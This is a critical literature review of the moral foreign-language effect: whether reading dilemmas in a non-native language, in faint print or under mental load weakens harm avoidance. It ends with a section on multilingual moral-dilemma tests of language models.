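Process dissociation also can't separate avoiding harm from doing nothing, because avoiding harm in these dilemmas always means not acting. The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues published in 2017, adds stories in which a norm calls for action. In one, a hospital director must decide whether to send a sick student home for life-saving treatment at the risk of spreading a deadly virus. Each story has four versions, which combine the two kinds of norm with good and bad outcomes. In the model, consequences decide the answer with probability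 C. If they don't, norms decide it with probability N, and if norms don't either, the person chooses inaction with probability I. This separates respect for norms from a preference for inaction, but guessing is still a problem because random answers depend on neither norms nor consequences and so lower both N and C.

### Which concern weakened

*Thinking more or feeling less?* (Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2017) and Hayakawa's dissertation report the same six experiments, in which 1,277 native speakers of German, English or Spanish each responded to 20 dilemmas. Harm avoidance was lower in the foreign language in all six, by 0.24 standard deviations overall. Outcome maximising was lower by 0.25 overall, but the drop was reliable in only three experiments. Acceptance of harm in the incongruent dilemmas differed by only 0.01 between the two languages.

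The dissertation attributes the moral foreign-language effect to weaker feeling rather than more thinking. The results are strong evidence against increased concern for outcomes. The evidence for weaker feeling is less convincing, because concern for outcomes fell as much as harm avoidance and these participants were not more utilitarian on the conventional measure.

Muda, Niszczota and colleagues (2018), in *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response*, also found a drop in both kinds of response. They suggest that readers care less about everyone in the story, including the people they could save. A 2019 study by Michał Białek and colleagues applied the CNI model to Polish speakers reading in English, German, Spanish or French. Sensitivity to both norms and consequences fell, while the preference for inaction stayed the same.

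Accounts differ on what Hennig and Hütter (2021) found using a variant of the CNI model restricted to norms that forbid an action. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, report that the study found weaker concern for norms and no evidence of weaker concern for consequences. Two later papers cite the study as evidence that both concerns were weaker. Kirova and colleagues describe the result in more detail, so their account is probably right.

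*Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* (Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent of these experiments, in which 310 Italian speakers read the dilemmas in Italian or English. Harm avoidance was lower in English, and the small drop in outcome maximising was not significant.

| Study | Harm avoidance or norms | Outcomes or consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
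| Hayakawa and colleagues | Down 0.24 standard deviations | Down 0.25 standard deviations |
| Muda and colleagues | Down | Down |
| Białek and colleagues, 2019 | Down | Down |
| Hennig and Hütter, 2021 | Down | No clear change |
| Kirova and colleagues | Down 0.35 standard deviations | No clear change |
| Peressotti and colleagues, English | Down from 0.74 to 0.69 | No clear change (0.37 to 0.34) |
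| Nadarevic and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change |

The fall in harm avoidance is the most consistent finding, and no study in the table found that people cared more about outcomes. But guessing could account for much of that fall. By a rough calculation from group averages, guessing on about 8% of the dilemmas in English would produce the Italian readers' whole drop in outcome maximising and a little over half of their drop in harm avoidance.

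Nadarevic and colleagues objected that most of these studies can hardly explain the moral foreign-language effect because they did not find it. They also suspected that poor understanding had produced more random, and therefore "less moral", answers. In their first experiment, where comprehension was nearly equal in the two languages, none of the three CNI parameters differed reliably between languages, but the experiment was small and could easily have missed a modest difference.

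### The Russian study

Kirova and colleagues did find the basic effect. In the incongruent dilemmas, students accepted harm 42% of the time in Russian and 50% in English. The researchers recruited 353 students at two Russian institutions, randomly assigned them to read ten pairs of dilemmas in one of the two languages, and analysed the answers of 237 (132 in Russian and 105 in English). Most of the others did not finish.

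Harm avoidance was 0.35 standard deviations lower in English, while outcome maximising hardly differed (0.04 standard deviations). The difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.037). Guessing alone would have lowered both measures, so this result is better evidence for a specific loss of harm avoidance than an equal drop in both would be. However, the margin of error for outcome maximising includes a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations, close to what Hayakawa and colleagues found.

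Students also took one section of a standard English examination. Those with lower scores maximised outcomes less in English than in Russian, while those with high scores did so about equally in both languages. Harm avoidance was lower in English whatever the score. Kirova and colleagues suggest that weak readers have little mental capacity left for weighing outcomes, and that the loss of harm avoidance has a different cause, probably weaker emotion, though they did not measure emotion.

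The students who read in English also rated how well they had understood each dilemma, from 1 to 10. Those who gave higher ratings scored higher on both harm avoidance and outcome maximising. Kirova and colleagues infer that the effect may come from incomplete comprehension rather than from the foreign language itself, since people can hardly react strongly to a harm if they haven't grasped its scale. The same pattern would also appear if people who understood less of a dilemma guessed more.

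The study cannot show whether harm avoidance fell further than comprehension did. Participants did not rate their comprehension of the Russian versions, so the loss of comprehension cannot be calculated. The ratings they did give were self-reported, and readers often don't know when they have misunderstood a word. The ratings also averaged 9.04, close to the maximum, which leaves little room to distinguish good readers from excellent ones.

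The study's figures suggest that comprehension may matter even though its average rating was 9 out of 10. Rated comprehension one standard deviation (1.09 points) higher seems to go with harm avoidance 0.27 standard deviations higher. If that relationship were causal and linear, raising everyone's comprehension to 10 would restore about 0.24 standard deviations of harm avoidance, or two thirds of the loss. Those are big assumptions, and more careful students may simply have given both higher ratings and more consistent answers.

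### Do reasons against harm become harder to hold on to?

Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable*, gives a philosophical account of how difficulty could weaken moral thought in particular.

1. Thinking in a foreign language takes effort and limits what a person can express.
2. The process dissociation and CNI studies show that concern for outcomes does not increase in a foreign language.
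3. Reasons based on outcomes are easy to state. Saying that one person died so that five could live takes little more than arithmetic, whereas explaining why killing differs from letting die takes concepts and words.
4. When expression is limited, therefore, reasons against harm are lost first, and people settle for the reason that is easiest to carry.

She concludes that the foreign-language effect is a thinning of people's reasons, and not a gain in rationality.

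The evidence for the second premise is good, but the argument depends on the third, which has indirect support. Dias Costa cites a 2025 experiment by Rokosz and colleagues in which groups were more sensitive than individuals to consequences but not to norms. She infers that discussion favours reasons that people can easily put into words. That is plausible, but groups differ from individuals in many ways besides discussion.

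The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth premises. In the usual experiment, people answer only yes or no, without having to justify refusing to push a man to his death. The argument works only if people need to put an objection into words, at least silently, before it can affect their choice. The foreign language should not affect someone who recoils from the push without being able to say why.

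Dias Costa presents the account as a theory to be tested. She predicts that greater effort will accompany thinner reasons, even among people who make the same choice. She expects this effect to be weaker in good readers and stronger in dilemmas involving direct force, and she expects mental load in the native language to produce it too. She also proposes a scheme for scoring people's reasons. The nearest existing evidence is a study by Kyriakou and colleagues, as described by Kirova and colleagues. Participants used emotionally intense words considerably more often when they justified their decisions in their native language. But people know fewer such words in a foreign language, so the difference could be in their vocabulary rather than their reasons.

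Existing data on proficiency give Dias Costa's account mixed support. If effort removes reasons against harm first, the weakest readers should lose the most harm avoidance. Peressotti and colleagues found this, but Kirova and colleagues and Hayakawa and colleagues did not. In both of those latter studies, less proficient readers showed less concern for maximising outcomes, which should survive on her account, although Hayakawa and colleagues found this in only two of their six experiments. Dias Costa also concedes that mental load in the native language does not reliably change people's choices, as a meta-analysis discussed in the next section found.

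### An equal loss that changes the choice

Choices might change even if both concerns weaken equally. Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) explain why with a hypothetical example in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral when judged*. In it, each concern has a strength from 0 to 10, and a foreign language reduces both strengths by a quarter.

| Dilemma | Against harm / for the outcome, native | Against harm / for the outcome, foreign | Lead of the objection to harm |
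| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect harm | 8 / 8 | 6 / 6 | 0, then 0 |
| Direct harm | 10 / 8 | 7.5 / 6 | 2, then 1.5 |

In the direct dilemma, the objection to harm starts stronger, so it loses more points (2.5 compared with 2). Its lead shrinks, so more people accept the harm. The indirect dilemma stays evenly balanced. On this account, a person can become more "utilitarian" while caring less about outcomes. The change can occur even if concern for rules and concern for outcomes weaken by the same proportion.

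In this example, people's choices shift if they respond to the difference between the inclinations, but not if they respond to the ratio, because 10 to 8 is the same ratio as 7.5 to 6.

If differences are the right measure, we can estimate how large a shift to expect. Suppose that people vary around these averages along a normal curve of constant width, and that 20% accept the direct harm in their native language. Weakening both inclinations by a quarter would then raise acceptance to about 26%. Both would have to weaken by about 40% to reach the 31% implied by the meta-analysis of personal dilemmas, and by more than 80% to produce the rise from 18% to 44% in the best-known footbridge experiment.

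An equal proportional loss in both inclinations should have changed answers to the switch dilemma too. If both inclinations weaken while random variation stays the same, answers move towards an even split. In that experiment, a loss large enough to explain the footbridge answers would have cut acceptance of the switch from 81% to about 56%, but acceptance stayed at 80%. Białek and colleagues' example avoids this problem only by assuming that people are evenly divided over indirect harm, which was true of some samples but not of this one. Equal proportional loss may well explain part of the foreign-language effect, especially in studies that found small shifts, but it cannot explain the results of this experiment, which made the effect famous.

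Białek and colleagues interviewed 103 native speakers of Chagga, a local language in Tanzania, about a man who sacrifices one villager to save five from a wildebeest stampede. People who heard the story in Swahili, the national language, rated him 1.15 points more moral on a 10-point scale than those who heard it in Chagga. The study did not test the account directly. The difference was larger when the harm was more direct, as the account predicts, but the increase was well within chance. Every participant judged a man who had made the sacrifice, so the higher ratings may reflect general leniency. The researchers did not measure how well anyone spoke Swahili, and nobody independently checked the translations.

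### Regional and similar languages

Processing difficulty cannot be the whole explanation if the effect appears in languages that people speak well, as Miozzo and colleagues found with Italian regional languages. Peressotti and colleagues followed this up with 298 speakers of both Italian and Venetian. They used process dissociation, and they played recordings of the dilemmas because Venetian is almost entirely spoken.

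| | Harm avoidance in Italian | Harm avoidance in the other language | Average score on a test of the other language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venetian speakers | 0.77 | 0.70 | 94% |
| English readers | 0.74 | 0.69 | 71% |

Harm avoidance fell about as much in Venetian as in English. Neither outcome maximising nor acceptance of harm in the incongruent dilemmas changed reliably in either language. If effort were the cause, the much more proficient Venetian speakers should have shown a smaller drop.

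Two details weaken this argument. First, the tests were not equivalent. The Venetian test had eight questions with two options each, while the English test ranged from basic to advanced. Second, in both the Venetian and English groups, harm avoidance fell further among people who scored lower. An account based on difficulty predicts this pattern, which suggests that some of the Venetian speakers were less comfortable in the language than their average score implies. Venetian also has a smaller vocabulary than Italian, and people use it mainly with family and friends. A story about bomb disposal or organ transplants may sound odd in Venetian even to someone who understands every word.

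Peressotti and colleagues instead think values may come to mind less readily in English or Venetian because Italians hear little of either language in the schools, public institutions and media that help to form their moral views. This resembles the norm-access explanation that Geipel and colleagues proposed for foreign languages.

One finding is difficult to reconcile with that explanation. Dias Costa reports that Dylman and Champoux-Larsson (2020) found the effect when Swedish speakers read the footbridge dilemma in French but not in Norwegian, which is very similar to Swedish. Swedish speakers presumably did not learn their morals from Norwegian schools or newspapers, so if exposure in such settings were decisive, the effect should have appeared in Norwegian too. Processing difficulty can readily explain this result, because a Swede can follow written Norwegian with little effort.

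Similarity alone does not explain both results either. Venetian is so close to Italian that Peressotti and colleagues had to exclude people who could guess the answers on the Venetian test. So the Norwegian result supports difficulty as the explanation, while the Venetian result supports experience with norms. Both may contribute, or one of the results may be wrong. The average effect seems so small that a null result for one pair of languages would not be surprising.

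### Reasoning outside morality

In experiments on ordinary reasoning, people do not consistently perform worse in a foreign language. If they were worse at everything, a drop in harm avoidance would be weak evidence about morality.

People seem to do worse at formal logic in a foreign language. Kirova and colleagues report that they are worse at recognising invalid syllogisms (short arguments whose conclusion does not follow from the premises). Dias Costa cites a 2020 study by Białek and colleagues, which used such tasks, as evidence that a foreign language does not reliably make people think harder. But she also cites six large studies by Vives and colleagues that found no effect of language on three well-known errors of judgment, including neglect of background statistics.

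The Moses illusion comes closer to measuring comprehension. Participants read the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on to the ark?" and should notice that the ark was Noah's. Hayakawa's dissertation reports that people were less likely to notice this in a foreign language. The result comes from the 2015 paper in which Geipel and colleagues found that people also condemned wrongs less harshly in a foreign language. Readers who miss a wrong name in a one-line question could also miss a detail that makes an act worse, so the milder verdicts may partly reflect shallower reading.

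The cognitive reflection test consists of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 euros together, and the bat costs one euro more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Two earlier studies found that people did no better on the test in a foreign language.

Hayakawa and colleagues gave this test to participants in their first two experiments, so moral and non-moral changes can be compared in the same people. Their supplement reports the change in reflection directly. The changes in harm avoidance and outcome maximising below are approximate, calculated from the language effects and spread of scores in the supplement. All figures are in standard deviations.

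| Change in the foreign language | German speakers using English | English speakers using Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm avoidance | About −0.35 | About −0.3 |
| Outcome maximising | About −0.05 | About −0.6 |
| Cognitive reflection | +0.27 | −0.57 |

Among the German speakers, harm avoidance fell while puzzle scores rose. Differences in scale between the measures cannot explain changes in opposite directions, so this is fairly direct evidence that harm avoidance fell without a loss of reasoning. Among the English speakers, puzzle scores fell almost twice as much as harm avoidance and about as much as outcome maximising. Taken alone, this second experiment would suggest that Spanish mainly impaired reasoning.

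The second result is more reliable than the first. The rise among the German speakers was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers had to drop one of the five puzzles because of a translation error. Even so, harm avoidance fell similarly in both groups while reflection moved in opposite directions, so weaker reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause of that fall. Weaker comprehension could still be the cause, because a person can understand every word of the bat-and-ball puzzle and still get it wrong.

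## Hard-to-read print and mental load in the native language

A foreign language adds effort, but it also replaces familiar words with ones that readers learned later and in other settings. Researchers can add effort in readers' native language by printing a story in faint type or by giving them a second task while they read. If effort weakens moral judgment, both methods should weaken it.

Some psychologists think hard-to-read print makes people think more carefully, whereas a second task leaves them less capacity for thinking. Dual-process theory links careful thinking to utilitarian answers, so it predicts more utilitarian answers with hard print and fewer with a second task. Neither prediction involves people coming to care less about harm.

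### Does hard print make people think?

Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre proposed the theory behind the print experiments in 2007. They argued that when type is hard to read, people mistake that difficulty for difficulty in the problem, so they distrust their first answer and think again. The main evidence came from 40 Princeton students who took the cognitive reflection test, a set of three puzzles that includes the bat-and-ball problem. Students solved an average of 1.90 puzzles in normal type and 2.45 in hard-to-read type.

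*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, for a total of 7,367 people. Average scores were 1.43 in normal type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit from hard-to-read type, and it came entirely from one puzzle, about machines making widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with hard-to-read type solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 with normal type. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the original normal-type group was probably unusually bad at that puzzle. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit among the most able people.

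This failure shows how little hard type affects reasoning in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 fewer puzzles solved to 0.05 more, which rules out a loss of more than about 2 percentage points per puzzle. Average scores were close to 50%, so they had room to fall. If hard type did change moral judgments, a general loss of reasoning would be an unlikely explanation.

However, hard-to-read type adds little effort. In the four experiments that measured time, people spent about 53 seconds on the puzzles in hard-to-read type and 50 in normal type. Foreign-language readers in one of the experiments by Hu and colleagues took 60% longer on their first answers. A null result with faint print is therefore weak evidence about the effects of much harder input.

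### Framing and the size of the sample

People tend to prefer a certain outcome when a problem describes the options as lives saved, and a gamble when it describes the same options as deaths. Some studies had found that this framing effect is weaker in a foreign language. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) tested whether hard-to-read type also weakens it. The table gives the results for the best-known problem, which is about a deadly disease. The framing effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of people who chose the certain option under the two descriptions.

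| Experiment | People | Framing effect, easy type | Framing effect, hard type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory, on paper | 158 | 25 | 11 |
| Online, with a warning about the type | 271 | 8 | 28 |
| Online, preregistered | 732 | 32 | 20 |

The two smaller experiments found no reliable effect of type. Each also used three other problems, and in six of their eight comparisons the framing effect was larger in hard-to-read type, the opposite of the prediction. In the large experiment, the framing effect was smaller in hard-to-read type, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.044 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction). Korn and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models account for the data. In the large experiment, these favoured, by about six to one, a model in which type did not alter the framing effect.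 When they pooled the three experiments, the difference was not significant.

Korn and colleagues suspect that the warning in the second experiment mattered, and an exploratory analysis supports this. Schwarz and colleagues report in their review that a feeling of difficulty loses its influence once people know its source. That could explain why the effect vanished, but not why it appeared to reverse.

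As a rough check of comprehension, each experiment in this study included a control problem in which one option was plainly better. Between 67% and 83% of people chose that option, with no significant difference between the typefaces. Participants rated the hard typeface as clearly harder to read, but its effect on decisions was small and uncertain.

### Sacrificial dilemmas in faint type

Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018), in *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, ran the experiment closest to the foreign-language studies. Each of 51 psychology students in Granada read two sacrificial dilemmas in normal type and two in pale italics. In one, a parent can smother a crying baby to save everyone else in a hiding place. The victims would have died anyway, so accepting the sacrifice did not add a death.

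Students rated how appropriate each sacrifice was, from 1 to 6. The average was 3.29 in hard-to-read type and 3.01 in normal type (p = 0.02), a difference of about a quarter of the standard deviation between people. The difference was similar in personal and impersonal dilemmas, unlike the moral foreign-language effect. But it depended entirely on the order in which students saw the hard-to-read and normal type.

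| Order | First pair of dilemmas | Second pair of dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard type first | 3.61 (hard) | 3.06 (normal) |
| Normal type first | 2.96 (normal) | 2.96 (hard) |

This pattern could arise if hard type always raises ratings by 0.28 points and everyone rates the second pair 0.28 points lower, whatever the type. The two changes would add up to a gap of about 0.56 in the first row and cancel out in the second. This explanation is simpler than one in which hard type works only on people who see it first, but an experiment with this design can't distinguish between them. The order-dependence is therefore not in itself a reason to dismiss the result.

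The larger problem is that little evidence remains. The cleanest comparison uses only the first pair, before students had seen the other type. The difference there was 0.65 points, or a little over half a standard deviation, but with about 25 students per group, the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 1.3. In the second pair, students reading hard type gave slightly lower ratings than those reading normal type. If the true effect is a quarter of a standard deviation, a reliable test would need around 300 people per type.

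Spears and colleagues attribute the result to more careful thinking, a mechanism the pooled puzzle experiments did not support. Their students did not reliably spend longer on the hard-to-read type either. The students answered questions about the stories' content at the end, but the paper does not report the scores, so readers cannot compare the moral change with any loss of comprehension.

### Judging wrongdoing in hard type

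Experiments on whether hard-to-read print affects how people judge someone else's wrongdoing have had conflicting results. In *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) asked people to judge several moral violations, some printed in easy-to-read type and some in hard-to-read type. *The Deceptiveness of Sin* (2009), a blog post that quotes the paper, lists the six stories, which include a punch in a bar, a family eating its dead dog and a passionate kiss between siblings. People judged a violation less wrong when it appeared in easy type after stories in hard type than when it appeared in hard type after stories in easy type.

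Laham and colleagues favoured the explanation that easy reading feels pleasant, and that this feeling makes the act seem less bad. They attributed the difference to easy type lowering the ratings of wrongness, not to hard type raising them. So even on their account, hard type did not weaken condemnation. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the difference, because readers who missed details of a hard-to-read story would probably have judged the act less harshly.

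Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, did not reproduce this finding in any of five studies with 694 people, which varied the text's background, font and word spacing. How wrong people found an act depended strongly on their emotional reaction to it.

Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022), in *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, found the opposite of Laham and colleagues' result. Participants read about companies that behaved well or badly, such as a carmaker that paid millions in fines for breaking environmental rules. They rated how ethical the behaviour was from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

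| Average rating | First experiment (470 people) | Second experiment (503 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misconduct, easy type | 2.13 | 1.81 |
| Misconduct, hard type | 2.49 | 2.29 |
| Good conduct, easy type | 5.45 | 6.10 |
| Good conduct, hard type | 5.36 | 5.98 |

People judged misconduct as less unethical when they read about it in hard-to-read type, as the weakening hypothesis predicts. A third experiment, with 708 participants, found the same pattern, mainly among those who think that right and wrong depend on the situation.

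But the ratings of good conduct also moved slightly towards the middle of the scale, as they would if readers were less sure or a few of them answered carelessly. Grolleau and colleagues rely on a statistical interaction showing that hard type affected ratings of misconduct and good conduct differently, but equal movement towards the middle from both ends would produce the same interaction. If readers had become more lenient, ratings should have risen overall, and in the second experiment the overall rise was not significant (p = 0.11).

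In the second experiment, hard type reduced the gap between the ratings of good and bad conduct from 4.29 points to 3.69, which looks like a loss of discrimination in the signal detection terms used earlier for refusals. It is much less clear that people also became more lenient. Ratings of misconduct changed four times as much as ratings of good conduct, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone, but the estimate of the change for good conduct is too imprecise to settle the question.

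Grolleau and colleagues argue that hard-to-read type led people to think about excuses for the company, such as the need to protect jobs. In their mediation analysis, self-reported deliberation explained only about a seventh of the effect on misconduct. A small separate group confirmed that the first experiment's scenarios were understandable, but the participants did not have to answer any comprehension questions. Lower comprehension of the hard-to-read type could therefore account for some or all of the result.

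### Mental load and time pressure

Mental load is a stronger test than faint print because experimenters can make it much more demanding. In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) gave 82 students dilemmas about direct harm. People under load also had to watch a stream of digits and respond whenever a 5 appeared, as Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* describes. The load made them slower to reach utilitarian answers, which Greene and colleagues took as direct evidence for dual-process theory.

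That theory does not readily explain some response-time evidence. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes a study in which people were slowest when they refused to act in impersonal dilemmas.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 68 studies from 44 articles (14,003 people) examined what people decide rather than how fast they decide. Besides mental load, the studies tested the effects of time limits, tiring tasks and instructions to think carefully or intuitively. People who had less opportunity to think made slightly fewer utilitarian judgments, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). This is about the difference between 20% and 18% of people approving of a sacrifice.

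Even that may be an overestimate, because small studies with results against the theory seem to be missing from the published literature. When the meta-analysis added estimates for the studies that are probably missing, the overall effect was close to zero, at −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. A second correction method gave −0.11, a small effect in the opposite direction, but that method tends to overcorrect.

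*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a larger meta-analysis of 139 studies, found a small but significant effect in favour of the theory, with an odds ratio of 1.18. This estimate is close to that of the 2024 analysis, although the two conclusions sound different. An odds ratio of 1.18 is about 0.09 standard deviations, well inside the 2024 analysis's uncorrected interval. Neither estimate supports the idea that mental load makes people accept more harm, so extra effort of this kind is a poor explanation for the moral foreign-language effect.

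Mental load could still weaken moral concern without changing the choice, if concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both fall. The 2024 analysis pooled 12 studies that used process dissociation and found that less opportunity to think lowered outcome maximising by 0.11 standard deviations, again just short of statistical significance. It did not pool the harm-avoidance scores, which matter most for the weakening hypothesis.

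Comprehension is a gap in this literature too. The 2024 analysis recorded whether each study had checked that its manipulation worked (about half had), but not whether participants had understood the dilemmas. It acknowledges that time pressure may often reduce comprehension instead of reflection.

Three findings fit the weakening hypothesis better. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* reports a preregistered study in which 1,686 people had to defend a moral judgment, and those under load gave fewer reasons. Dias Costa predicted something like this, arguing that effort gives people thinner reasons even if their choices stay the same. But load would probably also make it harder to defend a non-moral view, such as one about football, and a fair test would need that comparison.

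Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. This is the reverse of what dual-process theory predicts. If respect for norms depends partly on reflection, a task that prevents reflection could weaken that respect.

The third finding, from *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, is that people punished uncooperative behaviour less when they had to decide quickly and more when they had time to reflect. An earlier experiment had also found less punishment under mental load. But punishing others went against participants' own interests, so hurried people may have condemned the behaviour just as strongly but been less willing to act against those interests. Participants who reflected on fairness also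 punished more than those who reflected on self-interest.

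## Moral dilemmas put to language models in many languages

Researchers test language models in much the same way as human participants, by giving them a dilemma in several languages and comparing the verdicts. If a model's verdict changes with the language, its moral judgment may be weaker in one of them. The model may instead have learned different norms from text in each language, or its answers may be so unstable that rewording the dilemma in English would also have changed them. Only weaker judgment would support the weakening hypothesis, and only if the model understood the dilemma about as well in that language as in the others.

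### Trolley problems in 107 languages

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in 107 languages. The models, which include GPT-3, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and 3, are now outdated, but the study found no significant inequality between languages, which seems to count against the weakening hypothesis.

The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people in more than 200 countries made about 40 million choices. In each, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 such scenarios in English, machine-translated them and presented each with the two groups in both orders. They then calculated how often each model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit,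 and high-status people over low-status people.

This gives six proportions for the model (m) and six for people (h). The misalignment score is the distance between them:

misalignment = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²]

The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A score of 0.6 means a typical gap of about 24 percentage points on each preference. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6 overall.

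The researchers looked for inequality between languages by correlating each language's misalignment with its number of speakers. For most models the correlation was close to zero. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model whose answers were closest to people's, misalignment averaged 0.54 in the five most widely spoken languages and 0.53 in six smaller ones that the paper lists, such as Icelandic and Maltese.

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to how much of its text a model was trained on. Hindi is one of the five most spoken languages, but Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) class it as low-resource in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*.

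A bigger problem is that the score can reward guessing. Suppose people favour one side 70% of the time on all six preferences. A model that always chose the more popular side would have a misalignment of 0.73, while a model that chose at random would score 0.49, better than at least 16 of the 19 models. GPT-4o Mini showed roughly the same pattern as the first model, and scored worst mainly because its answers were so uniform. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while people only usually did. So a model that could not follow a dilemma in Icelandic and started answering at random might well look better aligned in Icelandic than in English. Equal misalignment across languages is therefore weak evidence of equal moral judgment.

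The answers varied between languages, but the variation did not correlate with the number of speakers. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over pets, but it did not always do so in a group that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese. It's hard to think of a moral outlook that speakers of those three languages share and others lack. Some random answering would also lead the model to spare pets more often.

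To measure the effect of rewording, Jin and colleagues also wrote five versions of each prompt and gave them to two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Any two versions produced the same choice 81% of the time, so rewording alone changed about one answer in five. Finding the same rate of change between two languages would therefore not be enough to show that the language matters.

### Agreement with human judgments

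In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with guessing by scoring models against definite right answers. They tested 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download), with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in six languages. The models had to reason in the language of the dilemma and then give a verdict. The right answers came from English speakers, Chinese speakers, and native speakers of each of the six languages.

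The table shows the 13 models' average weighted F1 score on one test of each kind. Like accuracy, weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing on a two-way question scores about 0.5.

| Who supplied the right answers | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English speakers (everyday morality) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
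| Chinese speakers | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Native speakers of each language | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that models generally do best in English, whichever speakers' judgments count as the right answers. This is unsurprising for the English speakers' judgments, since the versions in other languages were translations. The Chinese speakers' judgments should be a better test, but the evidence from them is weak. On those judgments, the researchers rank Russian first, with English slightly ahead of Chinese. All three scores are so close to 0.5 that the models hardly did better than chance in any language. English leads Chinese only because of three Gemma 4 models, and 7 of the 13 models scored higher in Chinese.

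The native judgments show a much clearer English lead, and translation cannot explain it. But because researchers collected the dilemmas and answers separately in each language, the English dilemmas may be easier or less disputed. Each language also has only 194 dilemmas.

Weak moral judgment doesn't explain the Hindi scores, because it should lower a model's score to about 0.5, the level of chance, not to 0.32. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, scored 0.93 in Hindi on translated questions about justice, higher than its 0.87 in English, so it can clearly read Hindi. Yet on questions about duties it scored 0.93 in English and only 0.13 in Hindi, far below chance. A likelier cause is some fault in the format, such as answers that the scoring program could not read. The models had to reply in a strict format, and the paper's worked example includes a Hindi reply with no readable verdict.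 The size of the gap between English and Hindi is therefore weak evidence about moral judgment.

*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports a similar gap for Vietnamese. On short moral questions, five models scored between 86% and 96% in English and between 54% and 87% in Vietnamese. Neither study measured how well the models understood the dilemmas, so poorer comprehension could explain the gap.

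Gemma 4 E4B, a small recent model, scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on everyday morality in all six languages, including 0.96 in Hindi. This shows that a model can recognise plain wrongdoing even in a language with less training text. However, the cases are easy, and scores this close to the maximum could hide a modest loss of judgment.

### Reading in one language, reasoning in another

In most of these studies, a model that reads a dilemma in Chinese also reasons about it in Chinese, so a changed verdict could come from either the reading or the reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* by testing nine models on all four combinations of English or Chinese dilemmas with English or Chinese reasoning.

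The dilemmas were 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Each model judged whether the narrator of each story had acted wrongly. The table shows the effect of changing one language while holding the other fixed. The first two rows show how far the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts moved, in either direction, in a typical model. The last two rows average the rates the paper reports for each model.

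| | Reddit stories | Chinese stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift from changing the reasoning language | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Shift from changing the story language | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Single verdicts changed by the reasoning language | 18% | 13% |
| Single verdicts changed by the story language | 18% | 16% |

The reasoning language changed the overall rate about twice as much as the story language did. Reasoning in Chinese generally made models more lenient. The story language had no consistent effect, because some models became harsher with Chinese stories and others became more lenient.

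This evidence suggests that the systematic part of the change arises after reading, when the model writes out its reasons. If difficulty in reading drove the change, the story language should have mattered most, but it did not. This counts against any account in which unfamiliar text interferes with moral judgment.

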